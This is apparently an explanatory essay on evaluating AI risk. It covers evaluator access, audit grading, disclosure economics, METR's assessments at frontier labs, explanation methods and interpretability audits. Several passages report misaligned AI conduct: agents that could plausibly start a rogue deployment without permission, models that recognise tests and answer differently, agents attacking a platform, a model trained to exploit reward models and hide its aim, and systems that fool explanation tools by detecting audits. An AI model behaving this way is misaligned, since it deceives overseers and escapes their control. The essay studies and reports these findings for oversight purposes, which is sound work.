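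More access helps when an evaluator can't reach a verdict with queries alone. An evaluator who needs to distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in 10,000 could ask for many more labelled letters, or for the supplier's logs. For a model that only sorts letters, black-box access plus a few well-chosen records is probably enough. It is less likely to be enough for a general-purpose model, which may recognise tests and answer differently than it would in use.

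Giving evaluators more access has drawbacks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so each copy held by an evaluator is another that could be stolen. Training data may include medical records, and Cen and Alur note that even European regulators must show that their handling of personal data is necessary and proportionate. Evaluators also have limited money and expertise, and documents do little to help them if they have no time to read them. Casper and colleagues propose to reduce the security risk by letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface or in a secure room, under contracts like those that auditors sign in other industries. Auditors with this de facto white-box access lose very little, because the only thing they cannot do under the scheme is copy the weights.

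### Grading the audit

An auditor's report of no serious problems deserves more confidence after a year inside the company than after a week of queries. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

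These levels grade the audit rather than the model, so a dangerous model could have an AAL-4 audit. At the hospital, an auditor working at a low level might accept the supplier's usage logs as complete, whereas one working at a high level would look for independent evidence, for instance by comparing the logs with invoices for computing time. This difference matters because most of the access that evaluators have today depends on the developer handing over the right documents, and an auditor can read everything it provides and still not know what somebody left out.

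### Why silence does not give bad news away

In theory, outsiders could manage without access by treating every refusal to disclose as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981. Suppose that each referral model causes 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 dangerous failures a year, that these figures are equally common, and that every supplier knows its own model's figure. Suppliers can withhold the figure but can't lie about it.

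If all the suppliers stay silent, hospitals assume each has the average number of failures, 100. Suppliers with 0 or 50 failures then publish their results to stand out. The remaining suppliers have 100, 150 or 200, which average 150, so the supplier with 100 gains by publishing too. That raises the average to 175, so the supplier with 150 also publishes. Only the supplier with 200 is still silent, and everybody can infer that it has 200 failures.

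Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning breaks down if buyers can't tell whether a supplier has any evidence. Suppose only half the suppliers have tested their models, and hospitals don't know which. The untested models average 100 failures. Suppliers that tested and found 150 or 200 can now hide among them. Untested suppliers are half of the market and the hiders are one fifth, so a silent supplier's expected number of failures is

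(0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 175) / 0.7 ≈ 121

The two worst types of supplier stay silent because they do better with an estimate of 121 failures than with the truth. A supplier with 100 failures still publishes. Silence is only a mildly bad sign to a hospital, because five out of seven silent suppliers have nothing to hide.

The result depends heavily on how many suppliers have tested:

| Suppliers with test results | Who hides a result | Failures a hospital should expect from a silent supplier |
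|---|---|---|
| All | Only the worst, to no effect | 200 |
| 90% | Those with 200 | about 164 |
| 50% | Those with 150 or 200 | about 121 |
| 10% | Those with 150 or 200 | about 103 |

A rule that requires every supplier to run a test and say that it has done so would therefore reveal much of the bad news, even if it did not require anyone to publish the result. But the bottom row implies that where testing is rare, a supplier loses almost nothing by withholding a bad result.

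A firm may also have an innocent reason for silence. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some firms with good news will keep quiet if disclosing it would help competitors. Real buyers may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no information did not assume the worst as much as they should have.

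### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had much more than black-box access for its *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal model and read the raw text of its reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information could be released, METR wrote the public version.

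METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to shut it down. An outsider could hardly have reached either conclusion from the public models alone, because the opportunity depends on how each company monitors its agents.

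No company could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without anybody being told. The effect is the one Dye described. A reader who notices that a developer is missing can't tell whether METR never invited it, whether it refused, or whether it left after seeing something it disliked.

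The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It says some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the project. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't use the report to tell which of the four companies is the riskiest.

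### A desk at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members had company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

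Unlike someone reading a prepared file, an evaluator who works in the developer's office can discover which questions to ask. A reviewer who has never heard of a failed test can't request its results, but on site they might hear about it from the person who ran it. The comparison with bank examiners is limited because AI developers, unlike banks, can ask their evaluators to leave.

Anthropic can't block what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

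Review terms can differ greatly, even for the same company in the same month. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report, they worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Without a statement disclosing this, readers could not have known whether the published review was the one the reviewers had written.

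### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

The most revealing case so far is how much AI speeds up AI development. The speedup affects nearly every other risk estimate because it determines how soon today's tests and safeguards will be out of date. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

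In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read in private was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using other numbers in that version, METR worked out a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

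The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2 and thought the threshold was far away. A risk grid has the same fault at the edge of a cell, though here there was the added problem that only the developer could see how close the figure was to the threshold.

METR then investigated for itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from August to October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It did not test the unreleased models. Brinsa notes that METR never asked to, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

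Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
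| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The figure for all developers could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. At 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

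The public can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say where the redactions mattered and share its main conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, points out that the missing parts include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

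Outsiders are left to calculate what insiders can look up. In Cotra's own rough calculation, better computing power contributes part of a model's progress, so doubling the overall pace requires researchers to find improvements two to three times as fast. If their output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments,

output = √(labour × computing power)

then with the same computing power, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, which fits, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. If the equal weighting is wrong, the answer changes considerably, and the data that could correct it are probably inside the company.

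Cotra concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic first said in a securities filing that it might do so imminently. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Three months earlier, the public had learned only that the figure was below two.

### Publishing the evidence or certifying the claim

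Anthropic defends the redactions on the grounds that the missing details are commercially valuable and could help other developers go faster. The second reason goes beyond a standard appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make the danger worse. But Anthropic could give the same explanation for a redaction that merely spared it embarrassment, and nobody outside the company can tell the two apart.

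In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, replied on 4 December in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

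Brundage and colleagues would rely on auditors. They think publication alone isn't enough, because much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. An auditor can read it in private and report whether the company's claims are true.

Cotra considers it too early to talk of auditing safety. In September, Cotra argued that until the industry has shared standards for keeping AI systems under control, outside investigators should work more like scientists, looking for evidence on open questions and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would then have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but not that they had judged every difficult point correctly.

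Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy and test one another's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the discussion. And outsiders could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do if both only announce a verdict. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR published a detailed account of its methods, though not its prompts or code.

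Which side is right depends partly on the question being asked. The hospital and its supplier can agree on what counts as a missed urgent letter, so an auditor's certificate that the model missed fewer than one in 10,000 would be useful even if the letters stayed private. No comparable standard exists for whether an AI company could lose control of its models, and on that question Cotra has the better argument. But the November assessment addressed an open scientific question of the kind Cotra describes, and most of the best evidence stayed private. A partial solution would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by somebody other than the developer, examine the redacted material and say whether it reached the same conclusion. This would test METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's without revealing secrets to competitors.

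SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* raises the question of independence. METR took no payment for the November work, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It has also published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, including that the company's February evidence on automated research was inadequate. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is more serious. As one reader commented under the online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

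Other industries limit this kind of dependence by law. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to have yearly independent audits and, as Cen and Alur note, bars them from using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Rotation would be harder for the most capable AI models because few organisations have the necessary skills. Anthropic has spread the work by also engaging SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but it still chose them.

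### What the rules require

No developer was required to let METR work inside the company. In 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet this pledge with anything from a week of black-box queries to the arrangement at Anthropic.

The EU's code of practice is more specific. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through them, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, but what is adequate depends on the risk and on security, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether it includes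 the model's weights.

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including to the source code. It can also fine a provider that refuses, which puts it closer to the position of a bank examiner. Evaluators whom the Commission has not appointed do not get this access.

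California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

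SB 53 also lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

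## Can explanations of a model's outputs be made part of its risk rating?

Even if the model's supplier discloses nothing, the hospital can work out which parts of a letter raised or lowered its "urgent" score. The software needs only black-box access, provided the model outputs a score and not just a label. People mostly use these explanations with predictive models, such as those that sort patients, approve loans or flag suspicious payments. An explanation can point an assessor to failures that a test missed. Turning it into a rating is harder, and nobody has yet shown that systems with higher-rated explanations cause less harm.

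### Dividing a score among its causes

The best-known method uses Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. For the hospital, a letter's features are the team members and the urgent score is the winnings.

Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

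φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all the features join one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when i joins, taken over every possible order.

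Suppose the referral model responds to only two features:

| What the letter contains | Urgent score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| A cancer clinic's letterhead | 0.40 |
| Symptom words | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding the letterhead first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, a change of 0.30. Adding it after the symptom words raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.40. The symptom words add 0.10 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

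A real letter has many more features, and just 20 give more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. It also needs a rule for what "absent" means, because the network can't process a letter with a feature missing. The software commonly fills the gap with material from other letters.

### From an explanation to a failure rate

The letterhead's 0.40 should worry an assessor. The letterhead is not a symptom and probably helped in training only because cancer clinics send so many urgent letters. A new clinic might describe the same symptoms under a letterhead the model has never processed, and its letter would score 0.20. If the cut-off for "urgent" is 0.25, that letter goes to the routine pile.

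Explanations are most useful to a risk assessment when they reveal failures that testing on similar data would miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of pneumonia risk that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors had treated them more intensively. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern.

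The explanation suggests what to test, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail, so the hospital still has to run the test. Suppose the hospital expects 500 urgent letters a year from the new clinic. It could put the clinic's letterhead on 300 old urgent letters and run them through the model. If 60 of them fell below the cut-off, the hospital should expect about 100 dangerous failures a year from this clinic alone. The original test on 3,000 letters contained none from the clinic, so its upper bound of 200 failures a year doesn't cover these.

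Some assessors adjust the likelihood directly, as Murphy and Matthews do when their checklist gives an opaque model a worse score. The size of the adjustment should depend on how well explanations detect faults. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of relying on a shortcut such as the letterhead. Examining its explanations would reveal the shortcut 60% of the time and would raise a false alarm for 10% of sound models. An alarm then raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 60%, but a clean result lowers it only to 10%. Hospitals rarely know these detection rates, although a supplier could measure them by training copies of the model with planted shortcuts.

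Explanations can also help after something has gone wrong. If the letter and the model version were recorded, staff can find out why the score was low. If the cause was an unfamiliar letterhead, they can search the routine pile for other letters from that clinic.

### Explanations that mislead

Shapley values can be arithmetically correct and still mislead an assessor about what a model will do. A second model might score 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with the letterhead, 0.30 with the symptom words and 0.70 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.40 for the letterhead and 0.20 for the symptom words. But it would give the new clinic's letter 0.30, which is above the cut-off, while the first model gives it 0.20, which is below. An assessor who saw only the explanations for the full letter could not tell which model would miss the patient.

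In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved much more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, Shapley values and some similar methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output would change if a feature changed. They also found that when an assessor has a specific question, it can work better to run the model many times on altered inputs, as in the experiment with the relabelled letters.

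Explanations of the same letter can also conflict. Suppose the software fills in a missing letterhead from a sample in which every letter came from the cancer clinic. Removing the letterhead then changes nothing, so its Shapley value drops to zero and the symptom words get 0.30. The ranking has reversed, although the model and the letter are the same. Using a different method adds further disagreement. LIME, SHAP's main rival, fits a simple model to the network's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. Manoles (2026), in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*, describes both methods' results as approximations. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

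A dishonest supplier could go further and make a model's explanations look innocent. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 against LIME and an early form of SHAP. Both methods work by altering inputs, often in ways that look unnatural. The researchers built a system that made biased decisions about real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered input, so the explanations described the harmless rule. The researchers did not show that any supplier does this, but an assessor who relies on the supplier's own explanations has little protection against it. A test that compares the model's decisions on realistic letters that differ in one respect is harder to fool.

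### Using a model that needs no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can understand. Rudin pointed out that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong some of the time. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of letters, it is wrong about one letter in ten, and a clinician doesn't know which ones.

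Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate, arguing that they often do as well on tables of meaningful data. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules about age and criminal history could roughly match its accuracy. The hospital's equivalent would be a points system, perhaps with three points for coughing blood and two for weight loss. An assessor could read the list and confirm that it gives no points for letterheads.

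The hospital would have trouble using such a system, because its letters are free text. Somebody has to find "coughing blood" in the letter before adding up the points, and if a language model does this, the opacity only moves to an earlier step. The hospital could replace letters with a form, but the local doctors would have to fill it in. Rudin's argument is much stronger for a lender, whose application forms already produce a table.

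Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, but they recommended thorough validation of black-box models instead of a ban on them. An experiment that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the same year complicates Rudin's case. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

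That finding concerns people who use a model case by case. An assessor has weeks to study a points system and gains more from being able to read it. The system still needs testing, because a readable rule can be wrong, as the asthma rule was.

### Scoring explanations and setting a gate

An organisation could instead make good explanations a condition of approval. Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, propose a way to do this with numbers. The assessor first calculates a risk score from 0 to 1:

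risk score = α × (1 − e^(−k × L × I)) + weighted sum of five modifiers

L is likelihood, I is impact and k controls how quickly the first term levels off. The modifiers cover the sensitivity of the setting, legal and organisational obligations, technical exposure, instability in the surroundings, and the risk that remains after safeguards. The organisation chooses the weights, which add up to 1.

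Two further scores measure the evidence. The traceability index averages five marks, for records of the data, records of model versions, logs, checkpoints such as deployment approvals, and success in reproducing earlier results. The explainability index combines six marks. Fidelity (how well the explanations match the model's actual behaviour) and keeping retrievable records of the explanations count for 20% each. The other four count for 15% each: stability when the input changes slightly, coverage of different kinds of case, usefulness to people, and consistency when the developer retrains the model.

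Both indices must reach a floor that depends on the risk score:

| Risk score | Traceability floor | Explainability floor | If both pass | If either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
| 0.70–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| 0.50–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox |
| 0.30–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |
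| Under 0.30 | None | None | Research sandbox only | Not applicable |

If the referral model had a risk score of 0.80, a traceability index of 0.90 and an explainability index of 0.65, the gate would block it. The average of the two indices is above 0.70, but the gate requires the lower one to reach that threshold too. This rule is sensible because even perfect logs are of little use if the explanation they record is misleading.

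Within each index, however, a high score can offset a low one. Explanations that scored zero for fidelity and full marks for everything else would get 0.80, enough to pass the strictest floor. A system could therefore be approved for its most dangerous use with explanations that bore no relation to the model. A separate floor for fidelity would prevent this.

The gate also produces odd outcomes. A system that poses almost no risk can never leave the research sandbox, while one with the highest risk score can go into full use if its evidence is good. A higher likelihood of failure raises the floors, but because the gate sets no maximum failure rate, a well-documented model that missed half of all urgent letters could still pass.

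Muhammad and Yow also define an overall "Assurance Adequacy Score" as the risk score multiplied by the weaker index, though their published figures fit the square root of that product better. With either formula, a riskier system gets a higher adequacy score for the same evidence. Readers can ignore this score because the gate does not use it and only compares the two indices with their floors.

Muhammad and Yow tested the framework on five simulated cases:

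| Case | Risk score | Traceability | Explainability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector in a laboratory | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
| Same detector in a security centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | Deploy with controls |
| Biometric access, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | Block |
| Biometric access, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Deploy with audits |
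| Credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Deploy with controls |

These cases confirm that the rules produce the intended decisions, but they also show that a small change in one mark can reverse a decision. If an assessor took 0.10 off one of the detector's five traceability marks, the index would drop from 0.714 to 0.694 and the gate would block the detector from the security centre. Muhammad and Yow recommend varying the weights to see whether a decision holds, which would identify decisions as close as this one.

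Nobody has shown that a high traceability score predicts fewer harms, and Muhammad and Yow leave that question to future work in real organisations. That work would have to account for differences in reporting, because an organisation with good logs notices more of its own failures. High-scoring organisations could therefore record more incidents even if their patients were safer.

### Charts of decisions and lists of unknowns

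A decision depends on more than the network, so even a perfect explanation of the network may leave out what matters. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, chart the whole process, showing where information is held and each step by a person or a machine that transforms it. The assessor sketches the process with the people involved, refines the sketch and assigns responsibility for each step. The assessor then looks for steps where bias could enter, traces the effects to the people they could harm, and compares the result with the legal requirements.

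They tried this on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A chat program interviewed the candidates, and separate models scored each answer. The chart showed that people sometimes did the scoring, and that the recruiters could not see when this had happened. This mattered because the models received one translated answer at a time, while a human scorer read the whole interview and could pick up more cues about the candidate's background. Shapley values for the scoring models would not have shown this. The recruiters also had no way to change a score, so accepting the ranking was much less work than disputing it.

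Three months later, the municipality had added checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring. The method does not produce a score or set a pass/fail requirement, and Brännström and colleagues did not measure whether hiring decisions improved. The paper discloses that Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the audit.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, assumes that nobody will ever fully understand the system. The paper is about AI agents in computer security, but its six conditions would also suit the hospital. Somebody must state what the hospital's understanding covers and assumes, back it with evidence that others can inspect, and take responsibility for it. The hospital must also record what it still doesn't know, give each person information they can act on, and update all this as the system changes. An explanation counts only if it leads to evidence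 that people can check. The claim that "the symptoms drove the score" would need support from something like the test with relabelled letters, preferably run by someone other than the supplier.

The most practical idea is a "residual unknown register". The hospital's register might include this entry: "Not tested on letters from clinics that opened after March. Responsible: head of outpatient booking. Until then, a nurse reads these letters first." This would probably help the hospital more than an explainability index of 0.65, because staff could see what the gap is and what to do about it. Dykstra also suggests measuring how quickly an organisation notices that old evidence no longer applies. The hospital could introduce a new letterhead and time how long staff take to flag the old test as out of date. Dykstra calls the proposal "a framework, not a completed method", and nobody has yet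 shown that it reduces harm either.

### What regulators ask of banks and device makers

American bank regulators, who revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, allow models that nobody can fully explain. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and the overall risk also depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business relies on it. If reviewing the theory behind a model isn't practical, the bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. It should also compare predictions with outcomes. A lender can do this only in part, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

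The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners that covers them, under the name "Super Intelligence". A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

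A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors in that classification, along with whether a decision can be reversed. The framework creates no new requirements, but banks' existing legal duties still apply. Manoles notes that loan officers must be able to give specific reasons for rejecting an application. Shapley values are an unreliable basis for those reasons if the top reason changes depending on which applicants are used for comparison.

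Rules for medical devices are less settled. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, marked "Not for Implementation". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FDA treats transparency and explainability as important for showing that a device is safe and effective. The draft's appendices include advice on usability testing and a sample model card, a short public summary of a model. The head of the FDA's device centre has said that it plans to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

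The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI. The paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the idea. This resembles a risk grid with independence in place of likelihood. If a nurse checked every label before anyone acted on it, the referral model would be less independent and so have a lower risk rating, even if nobody could explain any of its scores.

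## What can looking inside a large model add to a risk assessment?

Shapley values relate a model's output to its input. An evaluator with white-box access can also study the computation in between. This sometimes reveals why a large language model gave an answer, or that it recognised a test without saying so. Developers have traced some faults this way. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding a problem, because nobody knows how often these searches miss a dangerous aim that no one deliberately trained into the model.

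### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the supplier rebuilds the referral model on a large language model that reads a letter, writes a paragraph of reasoning and then gives a label. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, each token has a list, h, of perhaps several thousand activations.

A probe is a simple formula that checks these activations for one piece of information. To find out whether the model registers a cancer clinic's letterhead, the supplier could run a few thousand letters through it, half of them with the letterhead, and record h at one layer. It would then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

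P(letterhead) = σ(w·h + b)

This is much the same calculation as a single neuron's, with w·h as the weighted sum and σ chosen to give a probability. If the probe works on new letters, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To check, a researcher can remove the pattern w from the activations and run the rest of the model. If the urgent score falls from 0.70 to 0.20, the letterhead was one of the causes. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every letter, but a researcher must first decide what to test for.

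A sparse autoencoder can turn up concepts that nobody thought to ask about. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a large stock of fixed patterns, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the a's at zero for any one token, which leaves a short list of features for a person to read. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They can also estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer and draw the result as an attribution graph.

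In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had probably worked out the answer early and relied on it, rather than planning to deceive the user.

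The same paper introduces a tool that translates activations into text. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy receives h and writes a short description, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the error,

error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The finished versions recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Readers can catch those by checking the text, but they can't check statements about what the model was planning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions capture causes of the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit"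 to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations and pushed the model in that direction. The rhyme changed about half the time.

Reading a model's written reasoning, often called chain of thought, requires no special tool. The reasoning can also set out a whole plan, whereas a translation covers one token at one layer. But it is text the model produces, not a record of the computation, and training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

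### Four teams and a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an aim deliberately hidden in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. The hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting errors that reward models supposedly make.

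The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These preferences included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. It also acted on the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just the 47 behaviours it was trained on.

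Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. The only team that failed had no access to the weights or training data and could only send queries. The three successful teams used features from sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and tried to trick the model into revealing itself. One trick was to make the model write the user's next message. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) explains that this may expose things a model has learned to hide only when it writes as the assistant.

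The experiment doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the three teams had both. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Automated auditors could solve the same puzzle with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but not with one that wasn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the features were working as an elaborate search engine for the incriminating documents. That would still help a developer who has the documents, but it wouldn't help much in finding an aim that came from no particular document.

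In a repeat of the test, an automated auditor with the translation tool but no training data found the aim 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

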